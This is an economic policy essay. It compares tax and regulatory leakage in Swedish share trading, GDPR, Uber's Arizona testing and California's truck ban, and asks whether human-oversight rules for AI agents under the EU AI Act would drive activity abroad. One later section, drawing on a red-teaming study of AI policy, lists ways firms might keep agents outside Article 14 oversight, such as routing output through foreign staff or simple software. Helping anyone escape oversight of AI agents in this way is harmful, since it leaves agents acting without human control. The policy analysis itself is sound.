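In January 1984 Sweden introduced a tax of 0.5% on each side of a share trade, and in July 1986 it doubled the rate, so that buyer and seller together paid 2%. Umlauf (1993), in *Transaction Taxes and the Behavior of the Swedish Stock-Market*, found that much of the trading then moved to London.

The tax was easy to avoid because it fell on the services of Swedish brokers, as Campbell and Froot (1994) explain in *International Experiences with Securities Transaction Taxes*. An American fund could buy the same shares in the telephone company Ericsson through a broker in London and owe nothing. Records show that large American investors learned to do this. On average, they paid 68% of the full tax on their trades in Swedish shares in 1987 and 13% in 1990, although the rate had not changed.

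It was harder for Swedish investors to avoid using a Swedish broker. They had to set up a company or residence abroad, and the state charged them three times the tax on a purchase and sale for moving the money out. Campbell and Froot conclude that foreigners tended to respond to the tax by trading elsewhere, while Swedes were more inclined not to trade at all.

Figures on where trading took place start only in 1988. That year, Stockholm handled an average of 61% of the trading in the shares of a group of large Swedish companies, but only 27% for Ericsson. The average fell to 52% in 1991, then rose to 56% in 1992, after Sweden abolished the tax in December 1991. For shares that foreigners were allowed to own, the average rose more, from 40% to 50%.

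Some trading in Swedish shares would have gone to London even without the tax, so estimating what proportion the tax displaced would require figures from before 1984, which Campbell and Froot did not have. The partial recovery could mean that much of the offshore trading had other causes, or that it stayed in London because brokers and customers had settled there. The Swedish case is strong evidence that a tax can drive trading abroad, though it gives only weak evidence of how much trading moves.

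Sweden extended the tax to bonds and other debt in January 1989, at a maximum of 0.015% on each side, far below the rate on shares. Money market turnover still fell 70%, from 1,750 billion kronor in 1988 to 532 billion in 1989. In *Throwing sand in the gears*, Barr and Sellin attribute the drop largely to the tax. Investors could avoid it without going abroad by trading untaxed Swedish substitutes, so even a very low tax could move much of the trading.

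Britain also taxed share trading, at 0.5%, but it charged the tax when a new owner was registered, and a buyer did not legally own the share until then. Investors therefore could not avoid the tax by trading British shares in New York. According to Campbell and Froot, they still turned to untaxed assets that gave similar returns, and they seem to have traded somewhat less. The British and Swedish taxes differed in rate as well as design, since Sweden's rate on shares was four times as high at its peak.

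France has taxed trades in the shares of companies headquartered in France since August 2012. Eichfelder, Noack and Noth (2022) report that a central finding of research on the tax is a lasting fall in trading of at least 10%. A rule may therefore reduce the activity it covers even when people cannot escape it by going abroad.

### Which conditions hold for agents

Leakage was high where customers could find a close substitute. British borrowers could switch to a foreign bank's branch in Britain that made the same kind of loan, but bonds were too different from loans to replace them. An AI agent can have an even closer substitute than a bank loan, because an agent outside an oversight rule can be the same software with the approval step switched off. The wholesaler's suppliers receive the same money either way. The substitute is less close where customers want the supervision itself. A hospital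 choosing a diagnostic system, for example, may insist on a provider it can hold responsible.

Leakage within a company was strongest where the company already had an unregulated affiliate. Many large companies have foreign subsidiaries that could fill this role by running an agent for the whole group, while a wholesaler with a single office has none. But most of the British leakage came from competitors, so small firms without affiliates could still add to displacement by switching vendors.

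How easily an agent's users can move depends on what they would have to move. To change vendors, the wholesaler may only need to take out another subscription, much as the American funds stopped using Swedish brokers, but its bank account is harder to move.

Whether a rule binds the firm or the transaction is especially important because it affects how easily users can escape the rule. An approval law that bound only domestic vendors would resemble Sweden's tax on brokers, since users could avoid it by buying from abroad. A law that barred domestic banks from carrying out an agent's payment until a person had approved it would be closer to the British tax, since it would apply wherever the agent ran. Article 14 falls between the two because it binds providers, including some outside the EU.

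An agent's transactions can be harder to identify than the share transfers covered by the British tax. A change in a share's legal owner always leaves an entry in a register, but a bank may not be able to tell whether an agent or a clerk sent a payment, particularly if the agent logs in with the clerk's password. Other work, such as writing code or sorting internal files, may pass through no outside institution. A rule that applies to the transaction will therefore work for agents only where somebody can recognise the transaction and has a reason to stop it.

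The British leakage rates of 33% and 43% are also a poor guide to the rate for agents because the burden of compliance differs so much. A bank could satisfy a one-point rise in its capital requirement by lending about 6% less. At one minute per invoice, a person would need nearly seven hours a day to approve the wholesaler's 400 payments, which could cancel most of the saving from using an agent. An approval rule that binds only vendors would probably leak more than the British capital rules did, because firms would have closer substitutes and a stronger reason to leave. Most firms might comply with a stop-button rule, which would keep the displaced share small.

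## What data protection shows

The European Union passed its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in April 2016, and it took effect on 25 May 2018. The GDPR is a useful comparison for rules on AI agents because it regulates computer work that firms in almost every industry do and could in principle do anywhere. A firm can copy a customer file to another continent in seconds, whereas a bank needs a branch or a subsidiary to lend from.

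### A rule that follows the person

Under Article 3, the GDPR applies to any firm established in the EU that handles personal data, wherever the people concerned live. It also applies to a firm outside the EU that handles data about people in the EU while offering them goods or services or tracking their behaviour. Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, such as an email address or a payroll entry, so the law covers restaurants and factories as well as technology companies.

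The combinations fit in a small table, which Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, take from earlier work by Peukert and co-authors:

| | Data about people in the EU | Data about people in the US |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm in the EU** | GDPR applies | GDPR applies |
| **Firm in the US** | GDPR applies | GDPR does not apply |

The GDPR applies to a firm in the EU wherever its servers are. A French retailer that moves its customer files from Paris to Virginia is still covered, because the firm and its customers are still in the EU. To escape the law completely, it would have to move its business out of the EU and give up its customers there. If it stays and ignores the law, it risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater.

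### Firms used less data

In a study revised in February 2026, Demirer and colleagues used records from one of the largest cloud providers, which rent out storage and computing power over the internet. The records show how much data each customer stored and how much processing it did in each data centre, month by month from 2015 to 2021. They compared about 16,000 firms that had used data centres only in Europe with about 16,000 that had used them only in the United States, matched by industry and amount of cloud use. Before the GDPR, the two groups' cloud use had grown in parallel.

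In the law's first year, the European firms stored 12.9% less data than expected from the comparison with American firms, and in the second year 25.7% less. They processed 7.8% less in the first year and 15.4% less in the second. These falls are relative, so European firms may still have stored more each year while American firms' storage grew faster. The drop in processing suggests that firms gave up data they were using, because deleting unused files would hardly have reduced it.

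The economists estimated what the law cost these firms from changes in their mix of data and processing. When data becomes more expensive, a firm uses less of it for each unit of processing. How much less depends on how easily the firm can replace one with the other. Using changes in cloud prices, the economists found that data and processing are hard to substitute for each other. The shift in the mix after 2018 was equivalent to data becoming 22.4% more expensive on average, with a smaller increase for large firms. This figure assumes that the mix in Europe would otherwise have followed the American trend.

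The effect on total costs was much smaller. Storage accounts for 23% of what firms spend on data and processing together, so the combined cost of the two rose by 3.9%. That combined cost is a small part of a firm's total spending. In software, for example, it makes up about 11.8% of spending and rose by 5.3%, which raised total costs by roughly 0.6%.

| Industry | Fall in data stored, second year | Rise in the cost of data | Rise in the cost of data and processing together | Rise in production costs |
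|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 25.3% | 28.1% | 5.3% | 0.62% |
| Services | 18.0% | 20.3% | 3.3% | 0.16% |
| Manufacturing | 40.4% | 15.3% | 2.5% | 0.08% |

Across these industries, the increase comes to about €18 billion a year. This estimate covers only costs that vary with the amount of data, so it leaves out one-off legal work, any loss of innovation, and the value of the privacy gained.

Manufacturers faced the smallest rise in costs but cut their storage the most. Demirer and colleagues suggest that manufacturers can replace data with other inputs more easily, because data is less essential to what they make. Similarly, firms that find an agent merely convenient may drop it under a mild rule, while firms that depend on one may keep using it under a burdensome rule, so the cost of complying is a poor predictor of how much activity stops.

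Firms also adjusted slowly. In one survey, only 10% expected to comply before the law took effect, and the cloud records show little change before May 2018. The fall in storage doubled between the first and second years and reached 37% after two and a half years, although by then the pandemic and a Californian privacy law may have affected the comparison. If firms respond to Article 14 of the AI Act at a similar pace, a count taken one year after its duties begin would miss much of the eventual change.

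### Checking for hidden substitution

The records come from one provider, so a customer that moved its files to a rival would appear to have stored less. Demirer and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for firms that used no other cloud, according to a commercial database, and found almost the same fall, 25.8%. This check is limited because the database correctly identified only about 65% of the provider's own customers. In a second, more convincing check, storage fell by 37.3% among firms that used the provider throughout the two years before and after the law took effect.

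The result does not seem to come from firms moving data to their own servers. Start-ups seldom own servers, so the fall among them should have been small if such moves explained the result, but it was 42.4%. European firms also became less likely than American ones to leave the cloud.

A move to the firm's own servers would have distorted the estimate, but it would not have been displacement, because the GDPR applies there just as it does in the cloud. By contrast, a law that bound only companies selling AI agents would not cover a firm that built and ran its own agent.

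### Apps and start-ups

One claimed side effect of the GDPR is a loss of mobile apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the second quarter of 2018. Around a third of all apps disappeared in the quarters around when the law took effect, and the number of new apps then fell by 47.2%.

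Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) dispute that the GDPR caused apps to disappear from Google's store. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet a newer technical standard, and in 2018 it began removing outdated ones for the first time in the store's ten years. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on one day in March, about eight weeks before the GDPR took effect. Apple, which had always removed outdated apps, had almost the same number in its store before and after the law took effect.

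Janßen and colleagues considered other changes in Google's policies, which came too early or too late to explain the jump, but they did not consider this clean-up. They also found that 29.7% of apps asking for sensitive information, such as a user's location or contacts, disappeared within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of other apps. The GDPR could explain this difference, but so could Google's campaign against apps that collected such information without a privacy policy. The claim that the law removed a third of all apps is therefore unreliable.

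The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss. The Oxford researchers attribute it to Google's stricter reviews and new search rankings, but new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, where Google's policies didn't apply. In both stores the fall began before May 2018, perhaps because developers were anticipating the law or because the market was already slowing. Janßen and colleagues' survey of 650 German developers provides more direct evidence. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one that was ready. The survey may understate the effect because it could not include developers who had already given up.

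The apps that disappeared had only about 3.3% of the market, so even if the GDPR had caused every disappearance, the loss of activity would have been far smaller than a third. Counts of AI agents could mislead in the same way. If a rule closes a thousand hobby projects but leaves one large payment system running, the number of unsupervised agents will fall sharply while the number of unsupervised payments hardly changes.

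Investment in new companies fell as well. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared European start-ups with those in the United States and the rest of the world. After the law took effect, European start-ups made fewer funding deals and raised less money, especially young companies and those that worked with data or sold to consumers. An early version found 17.6% fewer deals and 39.6% less money raised per deal relative to the United States, according to MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding*. The published version found a relative drop in investment of 36%, according to AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished In The Wake Of GDPR*.

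Relative figures of this kind cannot distinguish investment that stopped from investment that moved. Suppose Europe and the United States would each have had 100 deals, but investors moved ten from Europe to the United States. Europe would then have 90 and the United States 110, so Europe would be 18% behind after losing 10% of its deals. Europe would also be 18% behind if investors had cancelled 18 European deals and moved none.

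A later study suggests that some of the money did move. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* that established American investors became less likely to lead European deals or to fund them alone, even allowing for how often they took those roles in general. They were presumably leading deals elsewhere. But the GDPR would still apply to an American start-up that used the money to serve Europeans. The start-up would escape the law only if it served no one in the EU, and in that case the investment would have moved without taking any Europeans' data out of the law's reach.

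### Little sign that the work moved

Demirer and colleagues could see where firms stored their data, so they could test for relocation directly. Among firms that had stored data only in Europe or only in the United States, they measured how many began to use data centres in more than one region. After the GDPR, European firms were no more likely to do so than American ones. This is to be expected under Article 3, because moving the files would not have freed a European firm from any of its duties.

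But this test and the main comparison leave out the firms best able to relocate. Demirer and colleagues excluded every company that already used data centres on both sides of the Atlantic before the law, because the GDPR covered only part of such a company's data and because the company might respond by shifting data or whole operations into or out of the EU. They acknowledge that they may therefore understate the law's overall effect. A company with a subsidiary in each place could have moved some of its work far more easily than a French firm with one data centre and no foreign customers, but this sample would not show that movement.

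The law may also have affected the comparison group. If American firms won business from European ones and stored more data as a result, the 25.7% estimate is too large. If American firms became more careful with data because they expected similar laws at home, the estimate is too small.

Another study looked for changes in the structure of the internet, which consists of thousands of separately run networks that exchange traffic under negotiated agreements. In *The impact of the General Data Protection Regulation on internet interconnection*, Zhuo, Huffaker and colleagues (2019) examined whether European networks made fewer agreements after the GDPR, made different types of agreement, or connected at fewer points. They estimated "precisely zero effects" on all three. They report in VoxEU's *GDPR and internet interconnection* that European networks grew at about the same rate as those in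 other OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies.

This is good evidence that networks did not leave Europe en masse, but weak evidence about whether personal data moved abroad. The connections between networks carry all kinds of traffic, including films and software updates, and networks do not renegotiate their agreements whenever one customer sends less. By the law's second year, domestic European firms were storing far less data than their American counterparts, yet this measure showed no short-run change. It might also have missed a move of similar size to servers abroad.

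### Changing the contract instead of the server

A firm in the EU has to follow the GDPR even for customers in Brazil or India. A multinational can easily reduce what the law covers by transferring those customers' contracts to a company outside the EU. Their data then moves from the top right of the table to the bottom right, even if it stays on the same servers.

Facebook is the best-known example. Its users outside the United States and Canada had contracts with its Irish company. According to press reports in April 2018, a month before the GDPR took effect, Facebook was about to move some 1.5 billion of these users, all outside Europe, to contracts with its American company.

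Moving these 1.5 billion users off the Irish terms counts as displacement if the GDPR exists to govern everything that European companies do with personal data, but not if it exists to protect people in Europe, because every European user stayed under it. On the first reading, Facebook displaced at least two-thirds of the users on the Irish terms, since Europe has only roughly 750 million inhabitants. We can't tell from the new contracts how Facebook treated the displaced users' data afterwards. It could have handled the data exactly as before, even though the GDPR no longer required it to.

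An AI agent vendor with a European subsidiary could do the same with its customers outside Europe. The wholesaler from the payments example could not, because its own business is where the law applies.

Companies can also stay under a law and benefit from weak enforcement. National authorities enforce the EU's GDPR, and in cross-border cases the authority in the country where a company has its main European base takes the lead. For Meta and several other large American technology companies, that country is Ireland. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, writing about the politics of AI regulation in the online magazine ProMarket, state that technology companies captured the Irish regulator to prevent enforcement. They make this claim in one sentence and give no figures.

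The Irish regulator's fines are inconsistent with a complete failure to enforce the GDPR. It fined WhatsApp, which Meta owns, €225 million, and in May 2023 it fined Meta itself €1.2 billion. It may still have been slow or selective. Facebook also chose Dublin for its international headquarters long before the GDPR existed, so the law did not push it there.

Demirer and colleagues tested whether firms reduced storage more under stricter national regulators. Storage fell about 6 percentage points more in countries whose regulators firms rated as stricter than average, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no difference. The ratings came from a survey published in 2008, ten years before the GDPR took effect. So there is no clear evidence that domestic firms under lenient regulators changed less, and the sample did not include the multinationals for which Ireland matters most.

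### When the rule spreads abroad

Foreign firms sometimes apply EU rules to all their customers because running two versions of a product would cost more. This is known as the Brussels effect. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Apple, which switched to USB-C charging ports worldwide after the EU required them. When firms do this, the leakage rate is negative, as it was for the Japanese emissions schemes.

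The app data are consistent with a strong Brussels effect, but also with Google's clean-up of outdated apps. Janßen and colleagues found that 42.1% of apps by EU developers disappeared in the year after the GDPR took effect, compared with 37.7% to 50% for developers in Israel, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and Taiwan. Apps that disappeared from the German store also disappeared from stores outside the EU, although a developer worried about European law could have withdrawn from Europe alone. The clean-up would have produced the same pattern, since an app that is outdated in one country's store is outdated in the others. It is also the simpler explanation for why a Japanese developer's app would disappear from a store for Japanese customers.

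Research on websites is better evidence, because Google's clean-up of its app store cannot explain the findings. Batikas, Peukert and co-authors found that websites, including those the GDPR did not bind, cut their links to outside technology companies, such as those that track visitors for advertisers. Janßen and colleagues, who cite this work, say the reduction was temporary. So the GDPR probably changed some behaviour beyond its reach, but the change may not have lasted.

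Other governments have passed privacy laws, some modelled on the GDPR. Demirer and colleagues report that 157 countries had one by early 2022. Many of these laws are older or weaker than the GDPR, but they leave fewer places where a firm could handle personal data with no rules at all.

Lancieri and colleagues doubt that AI rules will spread in the same way. They point out that Meta and Apple, which complain that the law is unclear, have released their newest AI models late in Europe or not at all. A company that does this gives up European customers, at least for a time, rather than adopting European rules worldwide or escaping them. Those customers may turn to another supplier or go without.

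Whether an oversight rule for AI agents spreads beyond the EU depends largely on what it requires. Apple would have had to make two kinds of phone to keep its old port outside Europe, but an approval step is often just a setting, which a vendor can easily switch on for EU customers and leave off for everyone else. A stop button or a log of the agent's actions is more likely to spread, because once a vendor has built it, keeping it for all customers hardly slows the agent down.

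### Why agents may leave more readily

The best-documented response to the GDPR is that firms in Europe used less data. Economists have found hardly any relocation by the domestic firms they could observe, but Facebook's change of contracts suggests that multinationals had other options. None of these studies measures the total share of activity the GDPR displaced, and nobody has a good estimate for multinationals.

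The GDPR is hard to escape because it is tied to people, and the people whose data a firm wants usually stay where they are. An oversight rule may lack that tie, so the GDPR's effects don't show that it would also mostly shrink activity. The wholesaler's agent mostly pays other companies, and an approval law that bound only domestic vendors would be as easy to avoid as Sweden's tax on brokers. The AI Act, however, reaches some foreign providers in a similar way to the GDPR.

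Firms also had little to gain from escaping the GDPR. By Demirer and colleagues' average, it would have added about €16,000 a year to the costs of a services firm with annual variable costs of €10 million. At the wholesaler, approving every invoice would take up most of an employee's day, which would normally cost well over €16,000 a year. Firms that would not move their data to escape the GDPR might well change vendors to avoid this larger cost.

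Evasion of the GDPR is also easier to discover than evasion of a rule that a person must approve an AI agent's actions. People can ask a firm what data it holds about them and complain if it refuses to answer, and firms must report serious data breaches to the authorities within 72 hours. But a supplier who receives the right amount on time from an agent has no reason to ask whether a person approved the payment.

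One GDPR provision, Article 22, resembles an oversight rule. It gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. Evidence of how lenders and employers responded to Article 22 would be more relevant to agents than evidence about storage or apps, but none of these studies separates its effect from that of the rest of the law.

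## Moving to another state or country

Self-driving vehicles are a closer comparison for AI agents than data storage is, because driving rules, like oversight rules for AI agents, limit how far a machine may act without a person in control. Vehicles are also easy to find, since a company that moves its tests to another state has to run them on that state's roads, where regulators and reporters can see them.

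### Uber's cars in Arizona

In December 2016 the ride-hailing company Uber began a self-driving service in San Francisco and planned to put two employees in the front seats of each car. California required companies testing autonomous vehicles on public roads, including Google, Ford and General Motors, to have a permit, according to CNNMoney's *Uber to test self-driving cars in Arizona after California roadblock*. Uber refused to apply. The state's definition of an autonomous vehicle covered cars that could drive "without the active physical control or monitoring of a natural person". Uber argued that its cars didn't meet this definition because an employee had to watch them constantly.

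After a week, California's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars. The next day Uber loaded its cars onto trucks bound for Arizona, as Somerville and Sage reported in *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit* (2016). Arizona required only standard vehicle registration, and its governor, Doug Ducey, had invited Uber during the dispute.

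The permit Uber would have needed to stay cost only $150, according to Fortune (2017), though permit holders also had to report crashes and meet other conditions. Uber seems to have objected more to being regulated than to the expense, so an estimate based only on compliance costs would not have predicted its departure.

Uber returned to California within three months. In March 2017 it accepted a permit for two cars, and the DMV approved 48 people as backup drivers, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017). The two cars carried no paying passengers. Uber's larger effort was outside California. By the time of the crash described below, it had 40 self-driving cars in Tempe, a city next to Phoenix, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

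Some of those 40 cars might have been in Arizona anyway. Uber had worked with the University of Arizona on mapping since 2015. General Motors and Google's sister company Waymo also tested in the state even though they were willing to follow California's rules, so they evidently had other reasons to be there.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time the classification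 changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path.

Volvo's emergency braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber had also designed its software not to brake hard once a crash was unavoidable, and relied on the employee in the driver's seat to step in. She was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked up again about one second before the impact.

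The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor supervision of its operators and the Arizona Department of Transportation's "insufficient oversight". Arizona had a committee to oversee self-driving vehicles, but it met only twice. IEEE Spectrum reports that neither the committee nor two state departments had collected any safety information from the companies.

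This sequence shows that a company can move its tests to a laxer state within days and that serious harm can follow, but it doesn't prove that the move caused the death. By the time of the crash, Uber had a California permit and was also testing in San Francisco, so a similar crash could have happened under California's rules. Those rules required a trained operator who actively monitored the car, but the Tempe operator had completed a three-week course, and Uber already prohibited phone use while driving. Uber had also cut its Tempe crews from two people per car to one, but the California conditions listed by the NTSB don't include a second person.

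The crash also can't be used to estimate r2, the risk outside a rule in the break-even formula. That estimate would require comparing crash rates per mile in both states, and one death is far too few for that. The crash is better evidence about r1, the risk under a rule, because a person who could stop the car sat in the driver's seat, as many oversight rules would require, yet for long stretches nobody was supervising it.

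Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, but in November 2019 other developers could still test there without submitting an application if a person was in the car. Pennsylvania issued guidance in July 2018 that officials said the crash had significantly influenced. Its permits were voluntary, yet all six developers testing in the state applied, because a permit served as a stamp of approval. A company that has just lost the public's trust may prefer a state that reviews its testing. Uber was one of the six, and when it resumed testing in December 2018, it used two operators per car and drove at no more than 25 miles per hour.

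### California's trucks

Uber could have stayed in California by applying for a permit, but developers of self-driving trucks did not have that option because the state barred autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more. The California DMV removed the ban on 28 April 2026, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Until then, many companies based in California had to test their trucks in other states such as Texas, according to FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?*

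When a rule is a ban, nobody can continue the activity by complying, so c is zero and all of the activity either stops or moves. The leakage rate and the displaced share are then the same number. The California ban affected both testing and driverless deliveries within the state. Testing could move to Texas, but the deliveries couldn't, because a truck driving from Dallas to Laredo doesn't bring anything to Los Angeles. The displaced share may have been high for testing and was close to zero for local deliveries.

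The ban therefore protected drivers on California's roads, as intended, but some of the risk moved to drivers in Texas. California and federal officials could reasonably disagree about whether the ban succeeded.

It is uncertain how much of the testing in Texas was due to California's ban, because Texas has other attractions. Laredo, for example, handles about 40% of the freight that moves between the United States and Mexico, according to *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026). The end of the ban offers a partial test, because if it had been keeping developers out of California, some should now come in. By August 2026, Aurora and Kodiak, two of the leading developers, had permits to test there with a safety driver, as did Gatik and Plus.ai.

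That is good evidence that the ban mattered, but it doesn't mean the work is moving back. Aurora planned to have 200 driverless trucks operating by the end of 2026, and it has been signing up customers for routes from Dallas to Laredo and from Fort Worth to Phoenix. FreightWaves still describes Texas as the centre of the industry. Ariel Wolf, a lawyer who specialises in autonomous vehicles, told the outlet that companies would not rush to California because they have to invest heavily before entering a new location. British bank lending may also have stayed with foreign branches after the regulator relaxed its requirements.

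California's new conditions will also slow any developer's return to the state. Developers must complete 500,000 miles with a safety driver and then another 500,000 without one before they can apply to run a commercial service. FreightWaves reports that 100,000 miles must be in California, so developers can apparently drive many of the rest in Texas. The Teamsters, a union representing truck drivers, have sued the DMV over the regulations, which gives companies another reason to wait.

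By contrast, companies that make robotaxis, which are self-driving cars for paying passengers, could mostly get permits in California, and the permit requirement did not drive the industry out. FreightWaves describes the state as a longstanding leader in the field. By January 2019 the DMV had approved 62 permits for testing with a person in the car and one, held by Waymo, for testing without anyone in it. At about that time, only 16 developers had sent the federal government a voluntary safety report.

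The contrast with trucks suggests that developers will accept demanding conditions if they can meet them and still operate. But the comparison is imperfect, because a robotaxi company needs city streets and passengers, which San Francisco has in abundance, while a truck developer can practise motorway driving in many states. Permit counts also exaggerate how much activity stayed, because a company can hold a permit and do most of its testing elsewhere. Nor do they reflect fleet size, so Uber's two cars in San Francisco counted the same as a fleet of hundreds would.

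### What an AI company can move

An agent on a server in Texas can work for a customer in Los Angeles, whereas a truck has to be physically present where it works. An AI company's legal seat, the data centres where it trains its models, the servers that run the finished product, and its customers may each be in a different country. The table shows what it takes to move each one and what difference the move makes under the AI Act.

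| What moves | What the move requires | Effect on duties under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The company's seat | A new registration, perhaps new offices and staff | None for products it still sells in the EU |
| Training | Data centres abroad, with enough chips and electricity | Little, if the company then offers the model in the EU |
| Servers that run the agent | Often just a different setting | None for a user established in the EU |
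| Customers | Giving up the revenue, or persuading customers to use the product abroad | The duties generally end if nobody in the EU uses the system or its output |

Customers matter most because their location determines where an agent has its effects. An agent that rejects job applicants for a hotel in Madrid affects people in Madrid, wherever its server is. A company that leaves its customers behind to escape a rule also loses their revenue, whereas it can move any of the other three parts and keep that revenue.

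That protection disappears if a rule covers development instead of how customers use agents, so companies can escape such a rule more easily by moving. Suppose a country required a government licence to train a powerful model but let anyone sell models trained elsewhere. A company could then train abroad and keep every customer, much as truck developers went to Texas to test.

### How far the AI Act reaches

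Article 2 of the AI Act sets out whom the law covers. Like the GDPR, it applies to many companies outside the EU. The main cases are:

- **Providers** that put an AI system on the EU market or into service there, wherever they are established.
- **Deployers**, meaning organisations that use an AI system in their work, if they are established or located in the EU.
- **Providers and deployers outside the EU**, if the output of their system is used in the EU.

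A Spanish hotel chain might want an agent to screen job applicants without the oversight that Article 14 will require. If the chain ran the agent on a Moroccan server, the Act would still apply, because the chain would still be a deployer in Spain. If it instead paid a Moroccan company to run the agent and send back a shortlist, the Act would cover that company as well, because the chain would use the shortlist in Spain. The rule on outputs is there to prevent circumvention, according to Recital 22 in the Act's explanatory introduction.

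The recital is narrower than the article in one respect, because it refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while the article refers to output used there. If a Canadian recruiter prepares a shortlist for a client in Toronto, who forwards it to a Paris office without telling anyone, the recruiter could argue that the Act does not apply. The argument would be much weaker for a company with regular European clients.

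*Red Teaming AI Policy* describes several ways in which companies might still stay outside the EU's rules. One is to put a person abroad between the agent and the EU. The Moroccan company's staff could read the agent's ranking, send Spain their own recommendations, and claim that these were human decisions rather than AI output. How much unsupervised activity this would move abroad depends on what the staff do. The agent is supervised more closely than Article 14 requires if they assess each applicant themselves, but it is in effect unsupervised if they just copy its ranking.

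Conventional software could play the same part. In the paper's example, several AI models outside the EU label the speech, images and sound in a video. A simple program, also outside the EU, combines their labels into one, and only that label goes to users in Europe. The provider could say that no AI output is used in the EU, although the label is no better or safer than the AI models behind it.

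Companies have also tried to use the location of their servers to avoid regulation. When people sued Google under an Illinois law on biometric data, such as face scans, the company argued that the law did not apply because it processed the data on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, noting that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from Illinois. A European court might also disregard the server's location.

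Training models abroad is a more promising way to avoid the rules, at least for copyright. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unclear whether that law covers training outside the EU. This uncertainty could influence where companies build data centres, but it has little effect on whether a person must oversee the hotel's hiring agent.

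Companies have financial incentives both to avoid the EU AI Act and to comply with it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* cites estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. Fines for the most serious breaches reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue. The paper found little documentation of companies using avoidance manoeuvres against the Act so far, and it supports its predictions largely with cases from other fields.

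It seems difficult for a business in the EU to avoid the EU AI Act lawfully by moving an agent abroad. A foreign vendor with no office or assets in Europe might ignore the Act, and regulators could struggle to collect a fine. That would be a breach of the law rather than displacement, but the agent would still be running without the required oversight. An estimate of Article 14's effects should therefore allow for foreign non-compliance separately, instead of assuming that every company the Act covers will follow it.

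### Late launches in Europe

Companies can also respond by keeping a product out of a strict market, at least for a time, as Meta and Apple have done with some of their AI models. The same has happened with agents. In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), said the company was still working on access for Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

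Article 14 was not yet binding, so it cannot have prohibited the launch. OpenAI might have been concerned about other EU laws, such as the GDPR, or about future duties. Swiss users also had to wait, although Switzerland is outside the EU and the AI Act does not apply there as domestic law. Blaming the delay on the AI Act alone would therefore be a guess.

A late launch mostly postpones activity. If a product arrives three months late and the estimate covers three years, European customers go without it for at most a twelfth of the period. Activity is displaced only if they get the service from outside Europe in the meantime, for example if a German company has its American subsidiary run the agent. Others may choose a rival product that is available in Europe and subject to its rules. A list of delayed products doesn't show which of these customers did.

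### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's block on ChatGPT in April 2023 is a rare chance to see what people do when an AI service suddenly disappears. A later version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's study makes it hard to conclude that the ban cut programmers' output, although they first reported a brief fall in software releases.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, examined more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They used a broader measure of output, which included code changes as well as releases, and used account age to separate less experienced users from experienced ones. Less experienced Italian users became about 10% more likely to produce something on a given day over the first two working days of the ban. Experienced users' overall output did not change systematically, though they resolved fewer reported problems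 over a slightly longer period. The economists say their earlier result for releases still holds.

They suggest that ChatGPT had been slowing beginners down with faulty code or distracting them. Either way, the ban's effect on output is a poor measure of how many people stopped using the chatbot, because people can give up a tool entirely without producing any less if it did little for their productivity.

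The data on circumvention are more direct. In the first version of their paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky measured Google searches for VPNs, which disguise a user's location. On an index from 0 to 100, these searches were about 52 points higher on the first working day of the ban than expected from a comparison with other EU countries, and averaged 21 points higher over the week. The number of people using bridges, which are hidden entry points to the anonymity network Tor, rose by just under 10%, while the number using Tor's ordinary entry points hardly changed.

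The 2024 version calls this evidence tentative. The economists had no daily figures for VPN use, and a person who searches for a VPN may never install one. They also did not observe how much Italians used ChatGPT before or during the ban, so nobody can calculate from these data the share of use that the ban displaced. The data do suggest that some customers can appear to a website to be in another country without physically moving.

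Businesses would find this harder. Many organisations prohibit VPNs and Tor on their networks, as Kreitmeir and Raschky note, so people probably used them mainly on their own devices. A programmer with a coding question needs a connection for a few minutes, but the wholesaler's payment agent needs one every day, along with access to the company's bank account. An auditor might ask why the agent's traffic appears to come from Canada.

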